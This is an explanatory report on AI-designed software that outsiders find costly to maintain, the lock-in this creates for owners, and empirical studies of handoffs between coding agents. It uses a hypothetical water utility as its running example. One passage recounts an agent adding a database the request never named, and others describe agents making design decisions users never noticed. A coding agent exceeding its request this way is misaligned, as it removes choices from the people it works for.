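# AI-made designs that only their AI designer can maintain, and the dependence they create

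## What makes a design depend on its designer

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write software and design hardware that organisations buy, test and use. Such a design can do everything its buyer asked for even if only the AI system that made it can repair or change it at a reasonable cost. The buyer then depends on that system, and on the company that sells it, for as long as the design stays in use. Buyers depended on single suppliers long before AI, but now the designer is itself a product that its seller can alter, reprice or withdraw.

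In a hypothetical case, a water utility uses a coding agent to replace the ageing software that runs its pumping stations. A coding agent is an AI system that reads, edits and tests a body of code over many steps with little supervision. The utility's engineers run the new software through 400 simulated situations, such as a pump failing at night, a reservoir filling to the brim or a sensor sending nonsense. The software passes all of them and then runs a live station for two weeks without a fault, so the utility accepts it. Two years later, the manufacturer stops making the pump that the stations use. The replacement runs at variable speed, whereas the old pump could only switch on or off, so the control software has to change.

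The *owner* of the design is the utility, which accepted the software and bears the consequences. The *designer* is the AI system that produced the software, and the *provider* is the company that sells or operates that AI system. A *successor* is whoever takes over maintenance from the designer, whether people or another AI system.

### What the tests leave open

Acceptance criteria are the tests and conditions a design must meet before the owner takes it over. Most describe behaviour, for example that the software starts the standby pump within ten seconds of certain sensor readings. They check that behaviour on the day of delivery, with the equipment the owner has then. None of the utility's 400 situations involved a variable-speed pump, because the utility had none.

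Two programs can behave identically today and differ greatly in how much work the next change will take. In a very small example from *Needle in the Repo*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems to extend a function that adds two numbers so that it would handle more and more types of number. One solution copies the function for each type, and another uses a single general definition. Both pass every test, but when a further type is added, the copied version needs another copy and a change to the library's interface, while the general version needs no change. Seventeen of the 23 AI configurations wrote the copies. A reader might fairly prefer the copies for their plainness, at least while there are only four, but the tests did not favor either version. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026), a study of the context files that guide coding agents, similarly reports in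 its review of earlier work that passing tests reveals little about whether a change respects a system's design constraints.

Tests of ordinary size do not even determine how a program behaves. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a well-known 1986 experiment with AI systems in place of students. They used 23 models and three programming languages to generate 69 programs from one specification for a missile-launch decision. Forty-eight passed the same 200-case acceptance test. On a million further inputs, 27 of those 48 never failed, and the worst failed 10,469 times. The experiment measured failures, not ease of maintenance. Still, the 48 programs that passed were written variously in Pascal, Python and Rust, and an owner whose engineers know only Python would not regard them as interchangeable.

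Machine-learning researchers encountered the same difficulty earlier in trained models. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a problem underspecified if many distinct solutions solve it equally well. If a training process responds only to test performance, its choice among those solutions is arbitrary.

In *Skeleton Coding*, Golatkar, Achille and colleagues (2026) describe a coding agent as first committing to a structure, which divides the program into data types, modules and functions. Tests then select a program within that structure. The number of tests needed depends on the structure, which the user has not seen when writing the tests. They prove that a task can have two possible structures, each allowing 2^d different programs, where d well-chosen tests are enough to identify the right program under one structure but 2^d −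 1 are needed under the other. For d = 10, that is 10 tests under the first structure and 1,023 under the second.

Their result on maintainability is simpler and matters more here. Let B be the set of programs that behave exactly like a correct reference program, and let G be the part of B that the user would actually accept, say because other people can maintain it. Then for any set of tests D that looks only at outputs,

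P(G given D) ≤ P(G) / P(B),

where the probabilities describe what the agent is likely to write within a given structure. The reason is that every program in B gives the same outputs, so each test passes all of them or fails all of them, and the proportions inside B never move. If one in ten of the correct programs that an agent tends to write is maintainable by outsiders, then 400 tests leave the utility with at most a one-in-ten chance of getting such a program, and so do four million. The model is an idealisation: Golatkar and colleagues note themselves that prompting a real AI model does not narrow down probabilities in this clean way. But no refinement of the model will let an output test separate two programs whose outputs are the same.

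In practice, the designer settles what the tests leave open. Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026) write in *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* that developers cede design decisions to coding agents, often without realising it. In their hypothetical example, a conference organiser asks an agent for access rules on a paper-review website. The agent's long plan hides reviewers' names from authors but not authors' names from reviewers, and the organiser approves it without noticing that there was a choice. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem at a larger scale in *Architecture Without Architects*. An agent picks the framework, database, login system and deployment method together within seconds, and almost nobody reviews these as architectural decisions. In a demonstration they offer only as an illustration, an agent asked for a customer-service chatbot with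 access to three tools added a database that the request had not named.

### Maintainable by whom

Maintenance includes repair, adaptation and extension. The final draft of the international standard on the subject, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software engineering* (2021), calls these corrective maintenance, which fixes discovered problems; adaptive maintenance, which keeps software usable in a changed environment; and additive maintenance, which adds new functions. The new pump requires adaptation rather than repair, since nothing in the utility's software is broken.

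Maintainability is how cheaply and reliably such work can go ahead. The usual reference is the standard ISO/IEC 25010, whose 2023 text appears unchanged in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Systems and Software Engineering* (2024). It divides maintainability into five parts:

- Modularity: a change to one component has limited effect on the others. Code that deals with one type of pump sits in one place.
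- Reusability: parts of the product can serve in other systems. The alarm code would also work at a sewage plant.
- Analysability: a maintainer can trace a fault to its cause, or work out in advance what a change will affect.
- Modifiability: a maintainer can make the change without introducing defects or making the product worse.
- Testability: someone can design and run an objective test of whether the product meets a requirement.

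The standard lists nine quality characteristics, and maintainability is the only one it does not count as a significant influence on the product's primary users. This fits the example, where the operators at the utility's screens cannot notice poor maintainability, and for two years nobody else can either.

ISO/IEC 25010 defines maintainability in terms of modification "by the intended maintainers". If the intended maintainer is the AI system that wrote the code, a design could meet this definition even if every other maintainer struggled with it. The maintenance standard names no maintainer, which does not help, because ease of modification depends partly on who is doing the modifying. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, start from the stricter idea that maintainable code should be easy for someone other than its original author to understand and modify. An owner needs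 this kind of maintainability if it ever wants to replace the designer.

### Undocumented, idiosyncratic, opaque

Three properties can make a design easy for its designer to change but hard for everyone else. They often occur together, but they have different causes and remedies.

A design is undocumented when nobody wrote down the reasons for it. Suppose the utility's software always waits 47 seconds before restarting a pump. The pause might protect the motor from overheating, let a pressure wave die away in the pipe, or be left over from an early trial. The new pump may not need the pause if it protects the motor, but removing it could burst a water main if it protects the pipe. The designer could have prevented this uncertainty by writing down the reason in one sentence. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) observes that when developers build by chatting with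 an AI system and keep no stable specification, a team can find out why a piece of code exists only by reconstructing a conversation, and few teams preserve those conversations.

An idiosyncratic design follows habits that others do not share. Control engineers commonly write pump logic as a handful of named states, such as idle, starting, running and fault, with rules for moving between them. Suppose the designer has instead packed the condition of every pump into one large number and controls the station by arithmetic on it. The code is correct and may come with full notes. An engineer will still need weeks to learn to read it fluently and will make mistakes along the way, while an AI system with the same habits will have neither problem. More notes would help little, so the owner has to learn the style or pay for a rewrite.

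Nobody can write down why an opaque design works, because even its designer doesn't know. For example, part of the utility's software saves electricity by using a table of 3,000 numbers to decide which pumps to run. The designer found the table with an automated search that tested millions of candidates in simulation and kept the best. Nobody, including the designer, can explain why any particular number has its value. Even good records would show only how the search ran, not why the table works.

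The designer of an opaque design understands it no better than the owner does. Opacity therefore creates dependence only if the designer can easily change the design without an explanation of how it works, for instance by running the search again with the new pump in the simulation. If the designer can't do that, nobody can easily change the table, and the utility has a hard problem but doesn't depend on the designer to solve it.

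A design is *designer-specific* when it costs others much more to maintain than it costs its designer. A complex design isn't necessarily designer-specific. For example, water in a long pipe has momentum, so stopping a pump too fast sends a damaging surge through the network. Any control software has to deal with this, and the physics is as hard for the designer as for anyone else. If adapting the software costs $80,000 through the designer and $90,000 through an outside firm, the job is expensive, but the utility can switch to the outside firm. If the designer charges only $2,000 and the outside firm still charges $90,000, the utility can't switch, or can do so only at great expense.

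A coding agent may work far more cheaply than people on any code, including code that people wrote. If the outside firm would also cost 45 times as much as the agent on a conventional program, the gap comes from cheap AI labour, and any other capable AI system might close it. The design accounts only for the part of the gap that would disappear if the same software were built conventionally and explained well.

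### What "the designer" can mean

It is clear enough whom to call back when the designer was a human engineer, but for an AI system "the same designer" can mean at least four different things, and the owner can lose any of them.

| The designer as | What it brings to later maintenance | How the owner can lose it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A model version | The exact habits that shaped the code | The provider retires the version |
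| A model family | Similar habits, so far as they persist from one version to the next | The provider ends the line or trains it differently |
| The provider's service | Whatever model currently runs, with its tools and instructions | The provider changes its price or terms, or closes |
| A session with its stored records | The reasons that came up during the work | Someone deletes the records, or never saved them |

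Konrad and colleagues note that different models produce structurally different code, so switching models is an architectural choice even if nobody treats it as one. An idiosyncratic design therefore makes the owner dependent on a particular model version, or perhaps on a model family if the same design patterns carry over between versions. How far they carry over needs to be measured.

If the reasons for a design were neither documented nor stored, even a new session of the same model starts without them. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026) reports on a focus group in which software architects said that written decision records (short notes of a design choice and the reasons for it) now serve as coding agents' memory between sessions. One participant likened the agents' own memory to that of "a one-day fly". So when the utility calls its designer back after two years,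 the AI system may be no better able than the engineers to explain the 47-second pause. If the utility holds records of the session, a successor can read them too, but the utility cannot hand over anything that exists only inside the model or on the provider's machines.

Pumping stations run for decades, and a provider may withdraw the model that designed a station's software long before the station closes. The utility then pays an outsider's higher price for each change, even though the software hasn't changed. An owner that runs its own copy of the model avoids most of this risk. The provider knows that any other owner faces it from the moment they accept the design.

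### From free choice to leverage

A *switching cost* is the one-off cost of moving maintenance from the designer to a successor. For the utility, it includes the weeks an outside firm spends learning the code, any rewriting, and a new round of tests on live pumps. *Lock-in* occurs when switching would cost more than it saves, so the owner stays. Suppose the provider charges $60,000 a year for maintenance and a rival offers $30,000, but the rival would first need $200,000 to learn the software. If the software has five years left, switching would save only $150,000, so the utility stays with the provider. *Entrenchment* is lock-in that deepens as the designer keeps working on the software. Each change the designer makes in its own style adds to what a rival must learn, so the $200,000 may be $230,000 next year.

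ISO/IEC 25010 addresses lock-in once, under "replaceability". According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, standard file formats make it easier to replace one software product with another. A subtler form of lock-in occurs when an owner is happy to keep its software but cannot practically replace the maintainer.

Acceptance criteria leave the structure of a design open, so the designer chooses it. If outsiders find the result hard to follow, the design is designer-specific, which raises the switching cost. A high switching cost lets the provider raise prices or worsen terms to some extent before the customer is better off leaving.

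Any of these steps can fail to happen. A designer with a free choice may well choose a conventional design. Konrad and colleagues observe that several popular app-building tools default to the same three web technologies, which helps knowledge pass between teams. Experiments so far also disagree on whether AI involvement makes code harder to change. Borg and colleagues found no significant difference for people taking over AI-assisted code in late 2024, while Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, found that coding agents mostly did worse when building on their own earlier code than when building on human code. Even a program thoroughly specific to its designer gives nobody leverage if it never needs to change, or if its owner can afford to replace it. The water utility has neither option, because the old pumps are going out of production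 and the town needs water while the engineers look for someone else.

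## Undocumented designs and the knowledge that files do not carry

An outside firm that takes on the utility's software receives the code, the tests and whatever notes exist. The computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that such files are never enough, because the main product of programming is the programmers' knowledge, which they cannot fully write down.

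### Naur's argument

Naur called this knowledge the theory of the program. He took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom a person has a theory of an activity if they can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can say which part of the world each piece of code deals with and why it is written as it is. They can also see how a new demand fits into what the program already does. Naur thought this ability depends on noticing similarities that nobody can reduce to rules, just as people can't list the criteria they use to recognise a face or a tune.

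In the utility's case, an engineer with the theory might see that the program can treat a variable-speed pump much like a row of small fixed-speed pumps, and that the existing code for starting pumps in turn needs only a small change. An engineer without the theory would add a special case wherever the old code failed.

Naur's main evidence concerns a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. A team he calls group A had written a good one, and group B decided to build on it to make a compiler for a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group B received the annotated code, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice from group A. In several major cases, group B still proposed adding the new features through patches that would have destroyed the design's simplicity. The compiler already had facilities for these features, which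 were described at length in the documentation. Members of group A spotted these cases instantly and proposed simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over B's compiler without A's help. About ten years later, a member of group A learned that the original structure was still visible, but that many kinds of additions had made it ineffective.

His other case is a system of about 200,000 lines that monitored industrial production. The producer's fault-finding programmers had worked on it since its design, and relied almost entirely on the annotated code and what they already knew. The programmers who ran individual installations had the documentation and full guidance from the producer, but they still regularly had problems that the producer's programmers easily solved.

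Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. The program may keep running and producing useful results, so its death becomes visible only when someone asks for a change. He called reviving a program from its documentation alone "strictly impossible" and advised new teams to discard the old code and solve the problem from scratch.

His two cases support a weaker conclusion. Group B did finish its compiler, and nobody in either case tried to manage with the documents alone. Naur later describes revival as costly and prone to error, which is easier to defend. But the cases do show that the work is harder for outsiders than for authors. Group A saw at once what group B had missed, although group B was highly motivated and well supplied with documents. Tests would not have revealed this difference because, as Naur points out, programmers can usually make a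 given change in many ways that all behave correctly, and only some of them fit the design.

### An author that starts from the files

The programmers Naur described kept their theory of the program for as long as they stayed in their jobs. Coding agents are more like engineers who work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of what happened before. Osmani's *Long-running Agents* borrows this comparison from the AI company Anthropic.

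By Naur's definition, an AI-written program may die when the session closes, perhaps minutes after the last test passes. An AI designer that returns to the program later is in group B's position.

Some people doubt that the AI designer ever had a theory to lose. Dave (2025), in *Go read Peter Naur's "Programming as Theory Building" and then come back*, argues that a language model cannot have a theory in Ryle's sense, because theories come from doing the work and a model takes in only the work's output. This describes training better than it describes a session, in which an agent runs code, watches it fail and revises it. Monperrus (2026), in *Knowledge as Code*, examined 29,260 records of agents at work and found that about one line of code in four was a probe, written to find something out.

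Monperrus also reverses Naur's conclusion, arguing that because agents retain nothing between sessions, the theory of a program has to exist outside them, mostly in code that anyone can read, run and check. But Monperrus concedes that nobody can execute goals or the reasons behind a choice. Comments can state them, but no test will check the comments. A test can confirm the utility's 47-second pause, for example, but not the reason for it. Even the code that tests could check often has none. Agents had written 41 of the repositories in Monperrus's own workspace entirely by themselves, and 33 of these had no test suite.

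Some sources take positions in between. In *Holding A Theory*, codepoetics grants that a model lacks the theory of the program it extends, and so tends to extend it in odd ways. But codepoetics adds that code conveys part of the theory, and that models are extremely good at following traces of it. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) leaves the theory to the human programmer, on the grounds that the model does not learn, but says that well-written prose can convey it.

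Naur's argument only partly applies when the designer is an AI. Files still leave out knowledge that a maintainer needs, but it is no longer true that the original author has that knowledge and outsiders lack it. If the designer also has only the files, missing documentation makes the design harder for everyone to maintain and gives the utility no special reason to stay with the designer.

The designer might keep an advantage in two ways. The provider may have stored the session and be able to supply it to the designer but not to outsiders. Or the same model may reconstruct its own work more easily, because it would make the same choices again.

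### Which debt ties the owner to the designer

Engineers use the term technical debt for shortcuts in code that make later changes harder. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) adds two other kinds of debt. Cognitive debt is the erosion of shared understanding among the people responsible for a system. Intent debt is the lack of written goals, constraints and reasons that people and AI systems could consult.

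Her example is a team of students who built a product quickly and got stuck in the eighth week of a course, when simple changes began to break things elsewhere. They blamed messy code, but when questioned further, none of them could explain why the team had made certain design decisions, and nobody had written the reasons down. This is a single anecdote, and the three debts categorize problems rather than measure them. The categories are still useful here because the debts make an owner dependent in different ways.

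Technical debt makes code harder to work on for everyone, including its designer. It gives the designer an advantage only if the mess happens to suit the designer's habits.

Cognitive debt makes the owner dependent on outside help, but not on any particular helper. If none of the utility's engineers understands the software, they cannot change it or judge somebody else's change. Another AI system could explain it to them, though. In *Fragments*, the software author Martin Fowler (2026) reports compelling evidence that language models greatly help people understand what legacy code does.

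Intent debt can tie the owner to one designer if only that designer can still reach the missing reasons. Suppose a utility engineer mentioned during the original session that one of the water mains is old and weak, and the provider kept the log. The designer can look this up, but an outside firm can't. If nobody kept the log, neither can recover the reason, which leaves the utility worse off but no more tied to its designer. Storey warns that people can repair technical debt later, but that recovering intent is difficult by then and sometimes impossible. In a follow-up post, Storey describes the theory of a system as spread over people, documents, tests, conversations, tools and, increasingly, AI agents. An owner that hires an AI system through a provider may not have a record of the conversations.

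### What a record saves the successor

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured how much a successor gains from such a record. They took 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems reported in open-source software, each with tests that check whether a solution works. Each task would take a person between 15 minutes and four hours. An agent running the Qwen model started each task, and the researchers interrupted it at up to three points: after its first edit to the source code, after its first test result, and after its first edit following a failed test. This produced 181 interruption points.

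At each point they froze the files and gave them to a successor, along with the original task. What else the successor received varied:

- nothing more
- the full log of the first agent's session
- a free-form summary of that log, which the first model wrote
- notes under fixed headings, partly filled in automatically and partly by the first model

With 181 points and four conditions, each successor did 724 runs. The successors were Qwen itself, Gemma and Devstral, three models of similar size. The researchers measured effort in events, where an event is one action by the model or one response from a tool.

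| Successor | Files only | With full log | With summary | With fixed-heading notes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | 99 events, 46.4% solved | 41 events, 52.5% | 53 events, 51.4% | 55 events, 50.8% |
| Gemma | 49 events, 42.5% solved | 21 events, 49.2% | 33 events, 44.2% | 39 events, 43.6% |
| Devstral | 175 events, 34.3% solved | 73 events, 49.2% | 123 events, 43.6% | 125 events, 44.8% |

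Records cut the median number of events by 20 to 59 percent. They cut prompt tokens, the text the successor had to process over the whole run, by 42 to 63 percent. These figures exclude the work of writing the notes. The full log saved the most events, but its opening prompt had a median of 87,000 characters, compared with about 10,000 for either kind of notes.

The gains in tasks solved were smaller and less consistent. The full log helped all three successors, by 6 to 15 percentage points. Summaries and notes clearly helped only Devstral. For Qwen and Gemma, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, and on unfinished work Gemma did slightly worse with notes than without them.

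A record also helped successors avoid breaking solutions that already worked, which would matter to a water utility at least as much as speed. The first agent had already solved the task at 61 of the interruption points. In those cases, Devstral ended with a working solution 77 percent of the time when it had only the files, and 93 to 98 percent of the time when it also had a record of any kind.

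Taking over from files alone required the most effort when the first agent had just responded to a failed test. The successor could see the edited file but not which test had failed or what the edit was for. At these points, the full log raised Devstral's success rate from 19 to 39 percent.

KC and Budathoki then let each of the three models go first as well, which gave nine pairs, 510 interruption points and 6,120 runs. In every pair the full log reduced the successor's effort. If models found their own work easier to take over, this is where the advantage should appear. The paper tabulates the three pairs in which Devstral takes over:

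| Who started the task | Devstral's median events, files only | Devstral's median events, full log |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | 175 | 73 |
| Gemma | 179 | 97 |
| Devstral | 173 | 95 |

Devstral needed about as much effort to pick up its own work as to pick up anyone else's, and its own session log saved it less effort than Qwen's did. The three models left their tasks in different states, and Devstral's own work included more of the awkward interruptions after a failed test, which could hide a small advantage in resuming its own work. But Devstral showed nothing like the ease with which group A read its own compiler. For these models, at least, the advantage comes from having the record, and a rival that obtains the record gets most or all of that advantage.

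### Stronger and weaker successors

The models in *Handoff Debt* were roughly equal in capability. In *The Handoff Tax* (August 2026), Ganz, Nacson and colleagues paired a cheap, weaker model with an expensive, stronger one from the same family. The pairs were Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model in a pair started tasks that the other finished. The switch came at one of seven points, all in the lower half of the starting model's usual range of run lengths. The second model always kept the edited files and also received either the full log, a summary by one of the two models, or no record. The experiment used all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and took 58,000 runs.

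The study's main measure is quality recovery. If R is the share of tasks solved after a switch, and R_weak and R_strong are the shares that each model solves alone on the same tasks, then

quality recovery = 100 × (R − R_weak) / (R_strong − R_weak).

A score of 0 means the switch did no better than the weaker model alone, and 100 means it did as well as the stronger model alone. For example, on the tasks where Opus handed over to Haiku, Haiku alone solved 54.6 percent and Opus alone solved 75.8 percent. Haiku solved 65.6 percent when it continued from Opus's files and log, a score of about 50. With the files but not the log, it solved 60.9 percent.

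| Direction of the handover | Model family | Recovery with full log | Recovery with no record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stronger to weaker | Claude | 50 | 28 |
| Stronger to weaker | GPT | 79 | 53 |
| Weaker to stronger | Claude | 47 | 64 |
| Weaker to stronger | GPT | 36 | 84 |

A successor model solves more tasks when given a stronger model's log and fewer when given a weaker model's log. The four differences range from 3 to 12 percentage points, and all are larger than chance would explain.

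The amount of computation the successors needed shows the same reversal. Weaker successors that received no record took 1.6 times (Claude) and 2.0 times (GPT) as many steps as those with a summary from the stronger model, presumably because they had to work things out again. Stronger successors took about as many steps with the weaker model's full log as with its summary, but each step required more computation because the model had to process the long log every time.

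It is less clear why the log lowers the stronger model's quality. Ganz and colleagues suggest that the weaker model's mistakes may anchor the stronger one. Telling the stronger Claude model that a different model had done the earlier work raised its success rate only from 69.3 to 70.5 percent.

For the Claude pair, discarding the weaker model's work was better than continuing from it. A fresh start with Opus cost $0.90 per task, including the cost of the abandoned work, and solved 79 percent of tasks, while continuing from Haiku's files and log cost $1.61 and solved 69 percent. For the GPT pair, a fresh start cost more than continuing but also solved more tasks. Naur's advice to discard a dead program works well for tasks of this size, though a utility can't rebuild its whole control system from scratch as easily.

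The burden isn't universal. In a separate test, users gave their requirements piece by piece over a conversation, and the stronger Claude model recovered 86 percent of the gap when it took over partway through with the full log. That log contained the users' requirements as well as a weaker model's attempts to meet them.

The two studies suggest that records of the work matter most when the successor is weaker than the designer. *Handoff Debt* also fits this pattern, since Devstral, which solved the fewest tasks from files alone, gained the most from every kind of record. An owner will have a weaker successor if it falls back on a cheaper rival or on a small model that it can run on its own machines. After several years, the successor is more likely to be a newer, stronger model, which can often redo the designer's reasoning and may do better without seeing the old attempts.

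But even the strongest successor can't infer a fact that the files don't contain, such as the weak water main. Neither study of coding tasks tests for this. Each SWE-bench task comes with a statement of its requirements, and every successor received that statement, even in the conditions without a record. An owner with heavy intent debt may not have such a statement to hand over.

Both studies also interrupt single tasks, most of which would take a person a few hours at most, and the successor starts immediately. They score the result by whether tests pass. Neither study follows a system through years of changing equipment or has a successor take over a whole finished project. Their percentages could therefore be too low or too high, and the utility can't use them to predict how a lost record will affect it after two years.

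### What a handover record should contain

The fixed-heading notes in *Handoff Debt* list the changed files, the last test command and its result, what the first agent did, what remains uncertain, what might need undoing, and what to do next. These headings suit an interrupted task. In one case, only the successor with these notes succeeded, because the notes identified the bug, the relevant test and the doubts about a partial fix. In another, the notes left it unclear whether the tests had passed, and the successor using them failed, while those with the log or the summary succeeded. KC and Budathoki also saw successors trust a mistaken note instead of checking the code, although they had instructions to verify it.

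A finished design needs a different record, and more text is not necessarily better. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested the context files that many projects now keep for coding agents, using four agents and 438 tasks. The files did not reliably raise the success rate, and those written by an AI system increased costs by over 20 percent. General overviews didn't help agents find the right part of the code any sooner, but agents did follow specific instructions. A smaller study of three Python projects, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), also detected no gain in correctness, though one way of supplying the files reduced wasted test runs. A successor can read the code for itself, so a record is useful when it contains what the code does not.

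Above all, that means the reasons for design choices and whether those reasons still apply. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to make small extensions to code that consistently used the opposite of the agents' preferred style. The agents copied the existing style in 359 of 360 trials. The instructions had asked them to follow existing conventions, so this is partly obedience, but it also shows that the next maintainer repeats an unexplained choice. When the researchers wanted something new, a written rule stating that it took priority over existing code worked in 59 of 60 trials, while an example of the desired code without the rule worked in 38. A successor that finds a 47-second pause on every old pump will probably put one on the new pump too, unless somebody has written down when the pause is unnecessary.

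The best time to record the reason for a decision is when making it, as Storey recommends. Most decisions in AI-written code are small and made quickly, and *AssumptionMiner* (2026) argues that there are too many for people to document by hand. It describes a tool that records them automatically while the model generates the code.

Human successors need a record they can search. In a trial of Aporia, a programming tool that keeps a structured list of design decisions, Kasibatla and colleagues report that five participants found an ordinary agent's chat history harder to understand than the list. Storey warns that if an AI system writes all the explanations and nobody works through them, the team only appears to understand the design. An owner whose contract requires documentation would therefore benefit from having its own engineers use the documentation before accepting it.

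For the pause, a useful entry might read: "After a pump stops, the pressure wave in the north main takes about 40 seconds to die away (measured at station 4). Keep the pause for every pump on this main, including new models. Measure again before shortening it. We rejected a pressure sensor because two stations have nowhere to fit one." An engineer could check each of these statements but could not learn any of them from the code or its tests.

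## Idiosyncratic designs and whether AI-written code is harder to change

A written reason can explain the 47-second pause, but it does little to help an engineer work with pump logic that the designer has packed into one large number. Such idiosyncratic code makes its owner dependent on the designer only if it is harder to change than ordinary code, and harder for outsiders to change than for the designer. Several research teams examined the first condition in 2026, but hardly anyone has examined the second.

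Coding agents have their own habits. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares code written by five agents and by people in real projects. The median change by Copilot, Claude Code or Cursor contains comments, while the median change by Codex, Devin or a person contains none. Claude Code typically nests its code four levels deep and the others three, perhaps because it makes much larger changes. Most of these differences are slight. Authorship accounts for about 10 percent of the variation in how heavily a change is commented and about 1 percent in how deeply it is nested. Judging by these measures, an engineer who can read one agent's code would have little trouble reading another's.

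### Building on agent code and on human code

To test whether agent code is harder to build on, Patel and colleagues needed pairs of programs that did the same thing but had different authors. Their method, CodeThread, produces such pairs from SWE-bench Verified and three similar collections of reported problems:

1. The researchers delete the contents of the functions involved in the task, leaving only their names and inputs.
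2. An agent rewrites the functions from a description. The researchers keep the result only if it passes every test that the original code passed and doesn't already solve the reported problem.
3. The same agent then tries to solve the reported problem twice, once on top of its own rewrite and once on top of the human original.

The problem, the maintainer and the final tests are the same both times, so a consistent difference in success must come from the code the maintainer started from. The study drew on 1,377 tasks from 78 projects in ten programming languages. It used four models: Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5. Each model's rewrites passed the filter on a different set of tasks, so the main comparison covers the 406 tasks where all four models' rewrites passed. The table shows the percentage-point change in success rate when the agent built on its own code instead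 of human code.

| Benchmark | Claude | GPT-5 | GLM | MiniMax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Success fell in 12 of the 16 cases. The largest drop, 13.1 points, came on SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks often involve several files of professional software. The average drop across all four models and 406 tasks was about 5.5 points. By type of task, the drop was smallest for bug fixes, at 4 points, and largest, at 8 points, for refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing what it does.

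Each model made only one attempt per condition, so individual cells are unreliable. FeatBench contributes only 16 tasks, so a single task moves its figure by six points. The overall pattern is harder to attribute to chance. In the 454 cases where the agent succeeded on only one version of the code, that version was the human-written one 64 percent of the time.

Patel and colleagues then looked for what set these cases apart. They first tested standard measures of the inherited code's complexity, such as the number of separate paths through a function, the depth of its nested conditions and the amount of code. None of these predicted which version would lead to success. A better predictor was whether the agent's rewrite had changed how the code checks its inputs or handles errors. If it had, the odds that only the human version would lead to success were 1.8 times as high.

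In the utility's software, a change of this kind might affect the function that reads a flow sensor. Suppose a conventional version stops with an error when a reading is missing, while the agent's version returns zero. Both pass the tests, because every test supplies a reading. An engineer who later adds the variable-speed pump expects an error if the sensor fails. Instead, the new code receives a flow of zero and speeds the pump up.

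Changes like this explain only part of the gap. The researchers had another AI model examine 262 of the failures on agent code, and it traced 21 percent to a difference in behaviour that the agent had introduced. It judged 74 percent to be unrelated to such differences, and their cause remains unknown. The human code may also have had an advantage, because the tests for the second task came from developers who had worked on the human version. If a test checks for one type of error and the agent's code raises another, the agent's version fails even if its choice was equally sensible.

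### Hard to change, or already broken?

CodeThread discards any rewrite that fails the existing tests, but in an owner's code some faults escape the tests and remain. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, left the faults in. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 sequences of three changes, taken from the histories of 50 Python projects. Agents attempted the second and third changes in each sequence twice, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of their own. With five coding systems and two underlying models, this gave 1,996 pairs of attempts.

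Agents completed 5.6 percentage points fewer of the new tasks when building on their own work (95 percent confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2). All ten combinations of system and model did worse on their own work. The average loss was 4.0 points at the second change and 7.2 at the third. At the first change, where both attempts start from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the opposite direction, which gives a rough idea of how much the results vary by chance.

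The researchers then split the pairs by whether the agent's earlier work had left any tests failing. The agents couldn't see these tests. The last column applies a stricter standard, which requires the new task to work and every test from the earlier changes to pass.

| State of the agent's earlier code | Pairs | Change in success, new task only | Change in success, new task and all earlier tests |
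| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All cases | 1,996 | −5.6 | −14.0 |
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | −7.6 | −21.9 |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 | +2.3 |
| Passes all earlier tests, new task not already done | 619 | −1.1 | +2.7 |

In two thirds of cases, the agent built on code that was already broken and almost never noticed. Only 1.9 percent of those attempts ended with all tests passing. When the earlier code was sound, the agent did about as well on its own code as on the developers'. Pan and colleagues conclude that agents mainly leave behind undetected failures, not code that is hard to work with.

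The data don't rule out a small loss from the code itself. Under the stricter standard, the interval for the last row runs from −0.5 to +6.1 points, which nearly rules out a loss. For the new task alone, it runs from −3.8 to +1.6, so agents could still be losing nearly four points.

One of their examples also shows that code that passes today's tests can cause trouble later. A scheduling library needed to work with Python 3, which had dropped some names that the library used. The developer restored the missing names once for the whole file, while the agent edited only the function that the task exercised. Both solutions passed the tests for this change and the next one. Later code from the project's history used the old names elsewhere in the file, and 8 of 10 tests then failed on the agent's version. These tests failed because the agent had solved less of the problem than the developer,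 not because its code was hard to read.

### How far the two studies conflict

The two studies' main losses are nearly identical, at about 5.5 and 5.6 points, but they measure different things. Patel and colleagues found their loss on agent code that had passed all existing tests, a kind of code on which Pan and colleagues found no measurable loss.

Task size may explain some of this. Half of the developers' changes in SWE-Maintain touch 17 lines or fewer, and the typical project has under 2,000 lines. CodeThread includes much larger tasks, and its losses were greatest on refactoring and on changes across many files. Perhaps awkward code does little harm until a change involves a lot of it.

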